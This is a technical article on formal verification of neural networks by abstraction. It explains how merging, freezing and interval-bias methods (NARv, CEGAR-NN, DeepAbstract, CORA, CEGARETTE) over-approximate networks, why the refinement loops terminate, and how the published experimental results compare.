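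Merging is a poor choice when two neurons have very different weights. Liu and colleagues therefore also use Freeze, which replaces an inc neuron with an upper bound on its value and a dec neuron with a lower bound. Neither change can lower the output. Because the neuron is now a constant, the method multiplies that constant by each outgoing weight, adds the products to the biases of the next layer, and deletes the neuron. The deletion of network A's second neuron was a minimal case of Freeze. In one of their examples, the original network outputs 5 for one input. Merging two neurons raises this to 15, while freezing one of them raises it only to 7.

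In network B, the three neurons have upper bounds of 1, 3 and 2. Freezing all of them leaves no hidden neurons and a constant output of 6, which is the exact maximum, whereas merging gave 9. Freezing is exact here because all three neurons reach their upper bounds at the same input, x = 1.

Freeze, like interval bounds, loses the connection between a neuron and the input. If we add a fourth neuron to network B so that the output is B(x) − ReLU(6x), the true output is 0 for every x from 0 to 1. Merging the first three neurons gives 9x − 6x = 3x, with a maximum of 3, while freezing them gives 6 − 6x, with a maximum of 6.

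The bounds in Freeze depend on the input condition P, so the result is an over-approximation only for inputs that satisfy P. Combining merges with freezes adds a complication, because merging neurons in an early layer can raise the values in later layers above their old upper bounds. Recomputing all the bounds after every step would be slow, but Liu and colleagues prove that the bounds from the original network remain safe to use. Any sequence of merges and freezes produces the same network as a reordered sequence in which the freezes come first, starting from the last layer. Freezing a neuron doesn't affect earlier layers, so in the reordered sequence every bound is still valid when the method uses it.

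Their tool, NARv, picks the neuron with the smallest estimated value, which is the midpoint of its bounds, and then estimates whether merging or freezing it would lose less accuracy. This estimate is a rule of thumb. In network B, NARv picks the neuron with weight 1 and estimates a loss of 0.5 for both options. The pseudocode breaks the tie by merging that neuron with the neuron of weight 2, which raises the maximum to 7, although freezing would have kept it at 6.

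### Removing neurons without any error

The method in *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (2023) deletes neurons that are always off and merges those that are always on. The resulting network is smaller and gives the same outputs for all permitted inputs.

Each neuron in the next layer receives only a weighted sum of the always-on neurons' outputs. This sum is a linear function of the layer before the always-on neurons, so one new neuron can compute it. For example, if 50 always-on neurons feed a layer of 10, then 10 new neurons can replace them. Each new neuron has a bias large enough to keep it on, and the next layer subtracts the bias's contribution.

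In network B, all three neurons are on or exactly at 0 for every x from 0 to 1, so they can merge into one neuron, ReLU(6x), without error. Over-approximation is only worthwhile for the neurons that remain after this step, which are mostly unstable.

### Merging neurons that behave alike

*DeepAbstract* (Ashok, Hashemi and colleagues, 2020) chooses which neurons to merge by their outputs instead of their weights. It runs the network on a finite set of inputs, such as the images of interest, records each neuron's outputs, and clusters neurons whose outputs are similar. From each cluster, it keeps the neuron closest to the centre, leaves that neuron's incoming weights unchanged, and gives it the sum of the cluster's outgoing weights.

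The resulting network approximates the original but doesn't over-approximate it. For example, if the method merges the neurons with weights 2 and 3 in network B and keeps the one with weight 2, the result is ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(2x), whose maximum is 5. A verifier could then "prove" that B(x) ≤ 5.5, which is false.

Ashok and colleagues correct for this by widening the bounds. They run DeepPoly on the small network and let ε be the largest distance between a neuron and the one that represents it. Before multiplying a neuron's bounds by its outgoing weights, they add ε to the upper bound and subtract it from the lower one. They state that the resulting bounds on the output also hold for the original network.

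This is sound if ε limits the difference for every permitted input. But the definition measures ε only on the finite set of inputs, while the proof uses it as a limit for the whole region. This can make the bound too low, as in Network B. Suppose x ranges from −1 to 1 and the only recorded input is x = 0. All three neurons output 0 there, so ε = 0, and the method could keep the neuron with weight 1 to represent all three. DeepPoly's upper bound for this neuron is 1, so the bound for the original network is 3·(1 + 0) = 3, but the true maximum is 6.

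The outputs of the neurons with weights 1 and 3 differ by up to 2 over the whole region. With ε = 2, the bound is 3·(1 + 2) = 9, which is valid but loose. In general, the method would need a sound bound on the difference between neuron outputs, for example from interval arithmetic.

The widened bounds also limit how many neurons the method can remove. Ashok and colleagues tested it on 200 images of handwritten digits, using a network with six hidden layers of 300 neurons each. DeepPoly alone proved robustness for 197 of them in 48 minutes.

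| Neurons removed | Images with a proof for the original network | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 13.3% | 195 | 36 minutes |
| 15.3% | 190 | 36 minutes |
| 18.1% | 63 | 35 minutes |
| 19.4% | 0 | 34 minutes |

In the last row, DeepPoly still proved the small network robust for 196 images, but none of these proofs carried over to the original network. When the aim was only to preserve test accuracy, the method removed 61.7% of the neurons from a network with layers of 1,000, and accuracy fell by 0.01%. So a small network can behave like the original on test images and still approximate it far too loosely for a proof to carry over.

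### Interval biases

Ladner and Althoff (2023), in *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification*, also merge neurons with similar values, but they base the error on sound bounds from the start. Their method, which is part of the verification toolbox CORA, works on one layer at a time:

1. Compute an interval that contains each neuron's output for every permitted input.
2. Choose values such as 0 and 1 for sigmoid neurons, or 0 for ReLUs. Select every neuron whose interval lies entirely within a tolerance δ of one of these values.
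3. Delete the selected neurons. Multiply each one's interval by its outgoing weights and add the results to the biases of the next layer.

The biases of the next layer are now intervals, and the reduced network returns a range of outputs instead of a single number. The intervals cover every contribution the deleted neurons could have made, so the range always contains the true output.

In network B, deleting the neuron with weight 1 leaves [0, 1] + ReLU(3x) + ReLU(2x), which never exceeds 6. The upper end of the interval gives the same result as Freeze. Because the method keeps the lower end too, it is sound whether a later connection raises or lowers the output. It therefore doesn't need to copy neurons, assign them inc/dec types or restrict the sign of the inputs. It also handles several outputs and any activation function that acts on one neuron at a time, such as the sigmoid.

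The cost depends on the width of the intervals, and so on δ and on the size of the perturbation. Ladner and Althoff tested several tolerances on two networks with six hidden layers of 200 neurons, using 100 correctly classified images of digits and a perturbation radius of 0.005:

| Tolerance δ | Sigmoid: neurons left | Sigmoid: images verified | ReLU: neurons left | ReLU: images verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
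| 0.1 | 24% | 69% | 55% | 76% |
| 0.01 | 37% | 99% | 55% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 51% | 100% | 56% | 100% |

The ReLU network shrinks by about the same amount each time, presumably because most of the neurons that qualify are off for every permitted input, so deleting them causes no error. On other networks for the same kind of images, the method verified every image with only 5% to 15% of the neurons remaining. Ladner and Althoff report that DeepAbstract keeps 80% to 90% of the neurons when it has to provide formal error bounds.

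The user doesn't have to choose δ, because the method starts with a very small network and enlarges it until the proof succeeds or the original network is restored. Each reduced network is valid only for the input set used to compute the intervals and for subsets of it. A branch-and-bound verifier can therefore reuse the network when it splits the input region, but a query about a different image needs a new one.

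Other verifiers can also handle interval biases. In their paper on proof production, Elboher and colleagues describe passing them to Marabou either as pairs of inequalities or as extra inputs with their own bounds. Their example merges three neurons with output intervals [0, 0], [0, 0] and [0.09, 0.11] and outgoing weights of 1, 1 and −5, which adds the interval −5·[0.09, 0.11] = [−0.55, −0.45] to the next bias. The paper also outlines certificates for the merging step.

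The paper calculates this correctly, but its encoding for Marabou, presumably by mistake, uses [−0.05, 0.45], the interval it gives for the network's output range. A program that deleted the three neurons and used that interval would be unsound. For the input (1, 1, 1, 1), the true output is 0.2, but the encoding would allow only outputs of 0.6 or more.

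## Why the merging loop must stop, and what that depends on

The merging loop may start from a very coarse network, and it refines that network after every spurious counterexample. Elboher and colleagues argue in a single paragraph that the loop always stops. Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

- The network has finitely many hidden neurons.
- The loop merges neurons only before the first round. After that it only splits them.
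- Every refinement splits at least one group of merged neurons.
- The back-end verifier is sound and always stops with UNSAT or SAT. With SAT, it supplies an input that really violates the property in the merged network.

### Counting the groups

Let h be the number of hidden neurons after the preparation step, which copies neurons so that each has a single type. Let g be the number of groups at the start, counting a neuron that stands alone as a group of one. Each refinement adds at least one group, and there can never be more than h groups, so every neuron stands alone after at most h − g refinements. The result is the prepared network, which computes the same function as the original. Any counterexample the back end finds there also violates the property in the original, so it cannot be spurious. If the back end finds none, the property holds. The loop therefore stops after at most h −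 g + 1 calls to the back end.

Preparing an ACAS Xu network turns its original 300 neurons into up to four times as many, or 1,200. Full merging reduces these to 24 groups, so the loop needs at most 1,200 − 24 = 1,176 splits. With the inc/dec types alone, the maximum is 600 − 12 = 588. These totals are the same whether the loop splits off one neuron at a time or divides groups in half, because completely separating a group of m neurons always takes m − 1 two-way splits.

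The bound limits the number of rounds but not the time, since a single call can take exponentially long. In the worst case, the last call is also harder than the original query, because the prepared network can be four times as large as the original. A program could avoid this by switching to the original network once the merged one becomes larger than it. For ACAS Xu, the switch would happen after at most about 276 splits, and the loop would still be certain to stop.

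Starting with less merging also lowers the bound. Elboher and colleagues describe a variant that samples some permitted inputs and merges neurons until the property fails on one of those inputs. Their pseudocode keeps the merge that caused the failure, so the first call to the back end must return a counterexample. Network B from the previous section computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(3x) + ReLU(2x) for x from 0 to 1, with a limit of 7. If x = 1 is the only sample, the first merge raises the output at x = 1 from 6 to 7, which is still allowed. The second raises it to 9, and the variant stops. If the variant undid the second merge, the back end would prove the property in the first round.

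The same kind of counting shows that the original CEGAR loop for model checking must stop. Clarke and colleagues assume that each program variable has finitely many possible values, so the program has finitely many states. Each refinement splits one group of merged states, so there can be only finitely many refinements. They claim completeness for specifications whose counterexamples are either finite paths or loops. A neural network has infinitely many possible inputs, so this argument doesn't limit loops that divide the input region. It does apply to the merging loop, which groups the network's finitely many neurons.

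None of the four premises concerns the merge rule, so a loop can be guaranteed to stop and still be unsound. On network C, where merging lowered the output because the input could be negative, the loop stops after one round with a false proof.

### The scoring rule

The counting argument works for any choice of which group to split, so the choice can aim purely at speed. Elboher and colleagues use the spurious counterexample x to make it. For each original neuron v and each of its incoming edges, their rule computes

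|w − w̄| · |v(x) − v̄(x)|

Here w is the edge's weight in the original network, and w̄ is the weight of the corresponding edge in the merged network. The neuron's value in the original network is v(x), and the value of the merged neuron that represents it is v̄(x). A neuron's score is the largest of these products over its incoming edges. The loop splits the highest-scoring neuron from its group.

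The first factor measures how much merging changed the neuron's weights, and the second how much it changed the neuron's value on x. In an example from the paper, three neurons with incoming weights (1, −2), (4, −1) and (2, −3) are merged into one with weights (4, −1). For the input (1, 0), their values are 1, 4 and 2, and the merged neuron's value is 4. The scores are 3·3 = 9, 0 and 2·2 = 4, so the neuron with weights (1, −2) leaves the group.

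### A run on network B

Merging all three neurons of network B gives 3·ReLU(3x), which equals 9x. For a counterexample x, the neuron with weight 1 scores |1 − 3|·|x − 3x| = 4x, the neuron with weight 2 scores |2 − 3|·|2x − 3x| = x, and the neuron with weight 3 scores 0. The rule therefore splits off the neuron with weight 1, whichever counterexample the back end returns. If another refinement is necessary, only the neuron with weight 2 still has a positive score.

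| Round | Groups, by incoming weight | Network | Maximum | Limit 7 | Limit 6.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {1, 2, 3} | 9x | 9 | spurious | spurious |
| 2 | {1}, {2, 3} | 7x | 7 | UNSAT | spurious |
| 3 | {1}, {2}, {3} | 6x | 6 | not needed | UNSAT |

With a limit of 7, one split is enough, and the proof uses two neurons instead of three. With a limit of 6.5, the loop makes h − g = 3 − 1 = 2 splits and ends up verifying the full network. A better scoring rule would not help here, because merging any two or more of these neurons raises the maximum to at least 7.

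With a limit of 5 the property is false, since B(1) = 6. The real counterexamples are the inputs above 5/6 (about 0.83). In the first round, every x above 5/9 (about 0.56) violates the limit in the merged network, and the back end may return any of them. If it returns x = 1, the check on the original network confirms the violation and the loop stops. If it returns x = 0.6, the merged network outputs 5.4 but the original outputs only 3.6, so the loop has to refine. In the second round, the back end could return x = 0.8, for which the merged network outputs 5.6 and the original 4.8, so the loop has to refine again. The third round uses the full network, so any counterexample it finds is real.

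The same false property can therefore take one, two or three rounds, depending only on which valid counterexample the back end returns. A back end that searched for the largest output would return x = 1 here, but in general the input with the largest merged output may not be a counterexample in the original network.

### Excluding the latest counterexample

Requiring each refinement to exclude the counterexample that led to it seems natural, and the refinement step of Clarke and colleagues does this. They prove that finding the coarsest such refinement is NP-hard, and use a faster method that may produce a finer refinement than necessary.

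Elboher and colleagues make no such demand, and they remark that excluding a counterexample may take several splits. On network B with a limit of 5, for example, the back end might return x = 0.75 in the first round. The merged network outputs 6.75 at that point and still outputs 5.25 after one split, so the back end could return x = 0.75 again. The second call would then be wasted, but this would not affect termination, because the split still increased the number of groups by one.

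Liu and colleagues' tool, NARv, avoids the wasted call by refining until the network no longer violates the property on the latest counterexample, and only then calling the back end again. With the splits in the table above, this loop would go straight from one group to three after x = 0.75. For a limit of 6.5 and the counterexample x = 1, it would also skip the middle row and need two calls instead of three. But it can split more than necessary, which makes the next query larger.

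A loop that only excluded counterexamples one by one, without splitting any groups, could run forever. With a limit of 6.5, for example, every x above about 0.72 is a counterexample for the fully merged network B, so there are infinitely many to exclude.

### Merging again during the run

If a program merges some neurons again after each split to keep the network small, the loop may never stop. Suppose a program allows at most two hidden neurons for network B, and the limit is 6.5. Each time a refinement produces three neurons, the program merges two of them before it calls the back end. Whichever pair it merges, the maximum is at least 7, so the back end finds another spurious counterexample and the cycle starts over. Every network in the cycle is a correct over-approximation, but the program never proves the property, even though it is true.

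The program could stop the cycle by recording every grouping it has tried and never using one twice. There are only finitely many groupings, so the loop would have to stop. This bound is very weak, though, since three neurons of the same type have 5 possible groupings and ten have 115,975.

Another option is to build each new network from scratch with fewer merges than before. The loop still stops, provided that every round keeps at least one more neuron. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) uses abstract networks that return ranges of outputs. A fresh round of merging might pick different neurons, so the new network's output range need not lie inside the old one. The paper's proof rules this out by allowing the new network to merge only neurons that the previous one had already merged.

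### When a refinement splits nothing

In the formal definition by Elboher and colleagues, a refinement takes a grouping and a finer one with a single group split in two. Such a step always makes progress. Their scoring rule, read literally, doesn't always supply one, because it also scores neurons that already stand alone. Consider

D(x) = ReLU(2·ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(2x)), for x from 0 to 1

The maximum is 6. Merging the two neurons of the first layer gives ReLU(4·ReLU(2x)), with a maximum of 8. Suppose the limit is 7 and the counterexample is x = 1. In the first layer, the neuron with weight 1 scores |1 − 2|·|1 − 2| = 1, and the other scores 0. The single neuron in the second layer scores |2 − 4|·|6 − 8| = 4, because merging changed both its incoming weights and its value. It has the highest score, but it can't be split because it was never merged with another neuron. A program that followed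 the pseudocode exactly would leave the network unchanged, and the back end could return x = 1 forever. Scoring only neurons in groups of two or more prevents this.

There is a second way for the rule to fail. The pseudocode selects a neuron only if its score is above 0, and sometimes every score is 0. Let p₁ and p₂ both equal ReLU(x), let q = ReLU(2x), and let

E(x) = ReLU(q − p₁ − p₂) + ReLU(q − 0.5p₁ − 0.5p₂), for x from 0 to 1

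This equals x, so the maximum is 1. Merging as far as possible joins p₁ with p₂, and the two neurons of the second layer with each other. The result is 2·ReLU(ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x)), which equals 2x. With a limit of 1.5, x = 1 is a spurious counterexample. The scores are as follows:

| Neuron | Largest change in an incoming weight | Change in value at x = 1 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| p₁ and p₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
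| q | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second layer, weights −1 from p₁ and p₂ | 0 | from 0 to 1 | 0 |
| Second layer, weights −0.5 from p₁ and p₂ | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

One neuron's value changed, but its weights appear unchanged because the merged edge has a weight of −1, the same as each of the two edges it replaces. The other neuron's weights changed, but its value didn't. So the rule selects no neuron, although splitting the second-layer pair would lower the output to its exact value, x. Splitting only p₁ from p₂ would leave the output at 2x. Two neurons that differ only in their biases cause the same failure if a program leaves biases out of the score.

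NARv's rule has a similar gap. To judge a merge, it compares the sum of the original neurons' values at the counterexample with the merged neuron's value. If the original values are 3 and 0 and the merged value is 3, the difference is 0. But the merged neuron passes 3 through both neurons' outgoing weights, when the second neuron should have passed on 0. NARv's pseudocode also accepts only scores above 0.

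These gaps are easy to close. If no score is positive, the program can split any group that still has at least two members. As long as the back end meets its premise, such a group must exist after a spurious counterexample, because a network without merged neurons cannot produce one.

### Back ends that leave queries undecided

Elboher and colleagues write that incomplete verifiers could serve as back ends and might be faster, but that the loop could then become incomplete too. For example, Network A computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) for x from −1 to 1, and the property is that its output never exceeds 0.6. Suppose the loop starts without the second neuron and the back end only computes bounds with the triangle relaxation. The upper bound is 1 in the first round and falls to 0.75 when the loop restores the second neuron. Nothing is then left to refine, but the bound is still above 0.6, so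 the property remains undecided although it is true.

If the back end reports its failure as "unknown", the loop can return that answer and stop. If it instead returns SAT with x = 0.5, where the relaxation allows an output of 0.75, the check on the original network gives A(0.5) = 0.5. The pseudocode then treats the counterexample as spurious and calls for another refinement, but none is left. The program therefore also needs to return "unknown" when no merged neurons remain and the back end still hasn't settled the query. With this rule, the loop is sound and always stops, but it is no longer complete.

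An "unknown" in an earlier round does not prevent termination, since the loop can refine anyway. But the scoring rule needs a counterexample, and without one the program has to pick a group in some other way, such as by weight differences alone. A time limit on each call has the same effect as an incomplete back end. Without a time limit, a call that never returns would block the loop forever.

An unsound back end does more damage because the loop checks every SAT answer on the original network but accepts the first UNSAT answer as a proof.

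Liu and colleagues require only that NARv's back end be sound and able to produce counterexamples for false properties. A sound back end is enough to make NARv sound. NARv is also complete because the two back ends they chose, Marabou and Planet, are complete.

Elboher and colleagues describe a proof-producing loop that requires more of its back end. After an UNSAT answer, the loop tries to generate two certificates that an independent program can check, one for the merged network's query and one for the merging step. If either attempt fails, the loop refines the network and tries again. Termination therefore also depends on both attempts succeeding by the time no merged neurons are left. If generating a certificate for the full network takes too much memory, for example, the loop as written in the pseudocode cannot stop, even though the back end has already answered the query correctly.

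### Changing the limit along with the network

The counting argument also extends to a loop that adjusts the property. Cohen and colleagues, in their work on tighter queries, start from the fact that merging often raises the output by a minimum amount everywhere. If l is a lower bound on the merged network's output and u is an upper bound on the original's, the merged output is always at least l − u higher. The loop can therefore raise the limit c to c + d, where

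d = max(0, l − u)

If the merged network never exceeds c + d, the original never exceeds c.

In their example, the original network computes 3·ReLU(10x) + 4·ReLU(x) for x from 20 to 21, so its output lies between 680 and 714. The merged network computes 7·ReLU(10x), which lies between 1,400 and 1,470. With a limit of 800, the ordinary loop gets a spurious counterexample and returns to the full network. With d = 1,400 − 714 = 686, the method raises the limit to 1,486, which the merged network never exceeds, so the first round proves the property. The method has no effect on network B, where d is 0 because the original and merged networks both output 0 at x = 0.

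The loop recomputes d after each refinement, so the termination proof must show that the last query uses both the original network and the original limit. When no neurons are merged, l and u are bounds on the same function, so l cannot be above u and d must be 0. This step requires sound bounds. If an error made l too high, the loop would still stop, but it might have checked the wrong limit.

### The order of refinement

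Elboher and colleagues state that a refinement never raises the output, so that N̄(x) ≥ N̄′(x) ≥ N(x), where N̄′ is the refined network. The first inequality ensures that once a refinement has excluded a counterexample, that counterexample can never come back, though termination doesn't require the inequality. Whether it holds depends on the order in which the program merges the layers.

In the previous section's example, g₁ feeds h₁ and g₂ feeds h₂, each with a weight of 1, and the merged connection gets a weight of 1 or 2 depending on whether the g pair or the h pair merges first. To see the effect on refinement, suppose g₁ and g₂ both compute ReLU(x) for x from 0 to 1, and the output is h₁ + h₂, which equals 2x.

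| Pairs still merged | Output if the g layer merges first | Output if the h layer merges first |
|---|---|---|
| both | 2x | 4x |
| only h₁ and h₂ | 4x | 4x |
| only g₁ and g₂ | 2x | 2x |
| none | 2x | 2x |

Suppose a program always rebuilds the network from its current groups, starting with the g layer. Splitting the g pair then raises the output from 2x to 4x, so the refined network is looser than the previous one. The loop remains sound because the refined network still over-approximates the original, and it still stops because the number of groups has gone up. But a counterexample that was already excluded can return. Starting with the h layer avoids this but makes the initial network looser.

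A program that edits the current network instead of rebuilding it can also lose soundness. Suppose both pairs are merged, with a weight of 1 between them, and the program splits only the g pair. It cannot restore the original weights, because they lead to h₁ and h₂, which are still merged. If it instead divides the current weight, giving 1 to g₁ and 0 to g₂, the new output is 2·ReLU(g₁). With other neurons in the first layer, g₁ could be 0 while g₂ is 1. The original network would then output 1, but the new one would output 0.

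Undoing Freeze steps, which replace a neuron with a constant bound, creates another ordering problem for NARv. In network D, the second-layer neuron never exceeds 6. Suppose NARv freezes it at 6 and also merges the two neurons before it, so the output is always 6. If NARv restored the frozen neuron first, that neuron would receive its input from the merged pair and could reach 8. If NARv splits the pair first, the output stays at 6, and restoring the neuron afterwards gives back the exact network.

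Liu and colleagues handle both problems with a dependency graph. NARv records all the merges and freezes, arranged so that the freezes come first, starting from the last layer. The graph then links the steps by two rules:

- A step depends on every earlier freeze in a later layer.
- A merge depends on the merges that produced its two neurons, and on every earlier merge in the layers directly before and after it.

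NARv may undo a step only if no remaining step depends on it. For network D, it must split the pair before restoring the frozen neuron. In the example with two merges, it must undo the second merge before the first. Liu and colleagues prove that both inequalities hold for every refinement that follows this rule, so each new network lies between the previous one and the original.

Even with this restriction, NARv can always undo the last step in the record, because steps depend only on earlier steps. Each refinement removes one step from a finite record. Every merge or freeze removes one neuron, so the record for an ACAS Xu network with 600 prepared neurons has at most 600 steps, and the loop needs at most 600 refinements.

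The simplest safe order is to undo the latest merge first, as Elboher and colleagues do in residual reasoning, a method for reusing results from earlier rounds. This needs no graph, but the counterexample then doesn't affect which neurons are split. Suppose a program first merged the neurons of network B with weights 1 and 3, then added the one with weight 2. Undoing the latest merge leaves a maximum of 8, so with a limit of 7 this order needs two splits, while the scoring rule needs only one.

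## What the guarantee costs in experiments

Elboher and colleagues tested the merging loop with Marabou as its back end and compared it with Marabou running directly on the original ACAS Xu networks. Each query had a 20-hour limit. The first set checked two properties on each of the 45 networks. The second contained 900 robustness queries, 20 for each network, with a radius of 0.1.

| | Two properties | Robustness |
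|---|---|---|
| Queries | 90 | 900 |
| Solved by Marabou alone | 35 | 893 |
| Solved by the loop | 58 | 805 |
| Median time, Marabou alone | 63,671 seconds | 15.07 seconds |
| Median time, loop | 1,045 seconds | 0.026 seconds |
| Average size of the final merged network | 385 neurons | 104.4 neurons |

The medians cover only the queries that both programs solved. The sizes include input and output neurons, so the original networks have 310.

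On the first set, the loop solved at least 23 queries that Marabou alone did not, and its median time was 17 minutes, compared with almost 18 hours for Marabou alone. The final networks were larger than the originals on average, because the preparation step had copied neurons. Elboher and colleagues suggest that these networks were still easier to verify because many of the original neurons remained merged.

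On the robustness queries, the loop was typically much faster than Marabou alone but solved 88 fewer. Marabou alone solved all 805 queries that the loop solved. The times appear to cover only the calls to Marabou, not the merging and splitting. Leaving those steps out hardly matters for a run of 1,045 seconds but could matter a lot for one of 0.026 seconds.

### How a loop that must stop can time out more often

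An ACAS Xu query can take very long even with at most 1,176 splits, because each round that ends in a spurious counterexample adds a call that direct verification doesn't need. If a query needs 700 splits and each call takes two minutes, the loop runs for more than 23 hours. It would eventually stop with the right answer, but not within the time limit. Later calls can also be harder than the original query.

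The median leaves out every query on which the loop failed, so it doesn't reflect the time spent on them. The 95 unsolved robustness queries ran for 20 hours each, or 1,900 hours in total. Saving 15 seconds on each of the other 805 would recover only 3.4 hours, although the real saving may be larger, since the total can't be calculated from a median. Running both programs in parallel would give all 893 answers, most of them much sooner.

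### Direct comparisons on image classifiers

Liu and colleagues compared NARv, which can freeze neurons as well as merge them, with its back ends running alone. They used an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons and a CIFAR-10 network with six hidden layers of 100 neurons. Each query had a 10-hour time limit. The table gives the number of solved queries, with the average time in seconds in brackets.

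| Dataset | δ | Queries | Marabou | NARv with Marabou | Planet | NARv with Planet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.02 | 25 | 25 (60) | 25 (100) | 25 (366) | 25 (119) |
| MNIST | 0.03 | 25 | 22 (7,085) | 25 (972) | 25 (1,182) | 25 (260) |
| MNIST | 0.04 | 25 | 15 (17,063) | 25 (2,458) | 25 (1,143) | 25 (454) |
| MNIST | 0.05 | 25 | 7 (28,465) | 20 (8,057) | 25 (1,276) | 25 (586) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 12 | 12 (8,824) | 12 (1,582) | 1 (34,642) | 8 (12,682) |
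| CIFAR-10 | 0.002 | 12 | 4 (28,516) | 8 (12,545) | 0 (36,000) | 7 (19,097) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.003 | 12 | 0 (36,000) | 7 (15,242) | 0 (36,000) | 3 (15,250) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.004 | 12 | 0 (36,000) | 7 (15,201) | 0 (36,000) | 3 (21,187) |

The headline savings of 86.3% with Marabou and 78.0% with Planet both come from MNIST at δ = 0.03. On the easiest MNIST queries, NARv took 65% longer than Marabou alone. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not help with very easy queries.

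The averages seem to count a time-out as the full 10 hours, or 36,000 seconds. On CIFAR-10 at δ = 0.003, five time-outs therefore account for almost all of the average for NARv with Marabou. The seven queries it solved took about seven minutes each, while Marabou alone solved none of the 12 within the limit. This is probably the best evidence that a merging loop can outperform direct verification by a wide margin.

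The last two averages for NARv with Planet don't fit this way of counting. Nine time-outs out of 12 would alone bring the average to 27,000 seconds. Either some runs ended early without an answer, or the table contains an error.

The results also depended on the back end. Planet alone solved all 100 MNIST queries, while NARv with Marabou solved 95. On CIFAR-10, Marabou was the better back end.

### NARv against the original loop

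Liu and colleagues also report that NARv was 11.6 to 26.6 times faster than the original loop, which they call CEGAR-NN. The comparison used 900 ACAS Xu robustness queries for each radius, with a one-hour limit per query. They ran two versions of CEGAR-NN, one that merges neurons as far as possible at the start and one that stops merging when the property fails on a sampled input.

| δ | | NARv | CEGAR-NN, sampled start | CEGAR-NN, full merging |
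|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Solved | 888 | 892 | 884 |
| | Average time | 50 s | 629 s | 1,373 s |
| | Hidden neurons at the end | 271 | 860 | 828 |
| 0.04 | Solved | 886 | 327 | 233 |
| | Average time | 169 s | 2,742 s | 3,035 s |
| | Hidden neurons at the end | 229 | 884 | 684 |

The factors 11.6 and 26.6 are the extra time divided by NARv's time at δ = 0.01, so the ordinary ratios are 12.6 and 27.6. The ratios at the three larger radii lie between these two. Liu and colleagues attribute CEGAR-NN's large networks mainly to its preparation step, which can make four copies of a neuron, while NARv makes at most two.

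These results conflict with the original study. Elboher and colleagues found that full merging almost always beat the sampled start, and their final networks had only about 100 neurons, even though their robustness queries used a much larger radius. Their queries were probably easier, though. They chose inputs on which the best advice was far ahead of the second-best, and checked only whether those two could swap. They also set a time limit of 20 hours instead of one. The network size at which a proof succeeds therefore depends heavily on the queries.

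Liu and colleagues didn't run Marabou directly on the ACAS Xu networks, so their results on those networks show that NARv improves on an earlier loop, but not that it beats direct verification.

### Reusing the previous search

The original loop starts a new search after every refinement. Residual reasoning, a later method from Elboher and colleagues, reuses some results from earlier searches. Suppose the back end proves that there is no counterexample with a merged inc neuron v on. It then finds a counterexample with v off, which turns out to be spurious, so the loop splits v into v₁ and v₂. The method stores the rule that v₁ and v₂ are never both on in a counterexample. When the next search switches v₁ on, it can switch v₂ off without exploring the case where both are on.

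To see why this is sound, suppose that some input x were a counterexample in the refined network with both neurons on.

1. The merged network's output is at least as large as the refined network's, so x is also a counterexample in the merged network.
2. By the merge rule, v's sum is at least as large as the sums of v₁ and v₂, so v is on for x.
3. The earlier search proved that no counterexample has v on, so x cannot exist.

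Step 2 works even if only one of the two neurons is on, so the argument proves that v₁ and v₂ are both off in every counterexample. This is a stronger rule than the one the method stores. The same reasoning works for dec neurons with "on" and "off" swapped.

The stronger rule also means that splitting an inc neuron v can fail to remove any counterexample. This happens when v is off in every counterexample, because v₁ and v₂ are then off too, and the merged and refined networks give the same output on all of them. In Elboher and colleagues' example, the limit is 14 and both networks output 16 for the input (0, 1), so the back end can return the same input again. Splitting a different neuron might have avoided this, but the method always undoes the latest merge first.

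Often the back end rules out a case only after it has split other neurons. The stored rule then applies only in the matching part of the new search. Elboher and colleagues require the same splits in the earlier layers and in v's own layer. In the later layers, the new search must have switched every inc neuron on and every dec neuron off. This last condition is needed because merging can raise the values of later inc neurons. An inc neuron that is on in the refined network is also on in the merged one, but one that is off may be on after merging. The input could then belong to a case that the earlier search didn't rule out.

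The experiments covered 1,080 ACAS Xu queries with a limit of two hours each. With residual reasoning, time-outs fell from 125 to 102, and the average number of search states fell from 7.2 to 5.6. The loop was faster on 188 queries and slower on 119, while on more than 600 the two versions finished within five seconds of each other. The extra bookkeeping took 82 seconds of an average running time of 885, and the method requires changes inside the back end. The study compared the new loop only with the old one, so it doesn't show whether either was faster than Marabou alone.

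### Raising the limit

CEGARETTE, the loop by Cohen and colleagues, raises the limit c when merging raises the output. They compared it with the original loop on robustness queries, with time limits of two hours for ACAS Xu and three days for three MNIST networks.

| Networks | Hidden neurons | Solved by the original loop | Solved by CEGARETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 397 | 851 |
| MNIST-1 | 144 | 396 | 576 |
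| MNIST-2 | 320 | 230 | 718 |
| MNIST-3 | 224 | 595 | 529 |
| Total | | 1,618 | 2,674 |

Cohen and colleagues credit the 65% increase to the raised limit, which they expect to exclude spurious counterexamples. The mathematics of the method suggests a different explanation. The loop adds d = max(0, l − u) to the limit, with l the lower bound for the merged network and u the upper bound for the original. If d is 0, nothing changes. If d is above 0, there are two possibilities:

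- If u ≤ c, the bound u already proves the property for the original network. No merged network is necessary.
- If u > c, the merged network's output is at least l = u + d, which is above the raised limit c + d. Every permitted input is then a counterexample in the merged network, just as it was before the limit changed.

So the raised limit can only help to prove properties that the bound u already proves. In the paper's example, the original network's output is at most 714 and the limit is 800, so the first bound computation is enough. If the program follows the pseudocode, most of the additional answers probably come from queries that u already settles. The experiment would then be evidence for computing good bounds on the original network before merging anything.

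A test of three bounding methods on ACAS Xu fits this explanation. With interval bounds, CEGARETTE solved 397 queries, the same number as the original loop, as expected if the bounds were too loose to make d positive. It solved 833 with DeepPoly and 851 with a faster method that also tracks linear expressions. On the queries that both loops solved, CEGARETTE needed fewer refinements on 469 and more on 80. But on ACAS Xu, where the gain in solved queries was large, it needed fewer on only 2 and more on 73.

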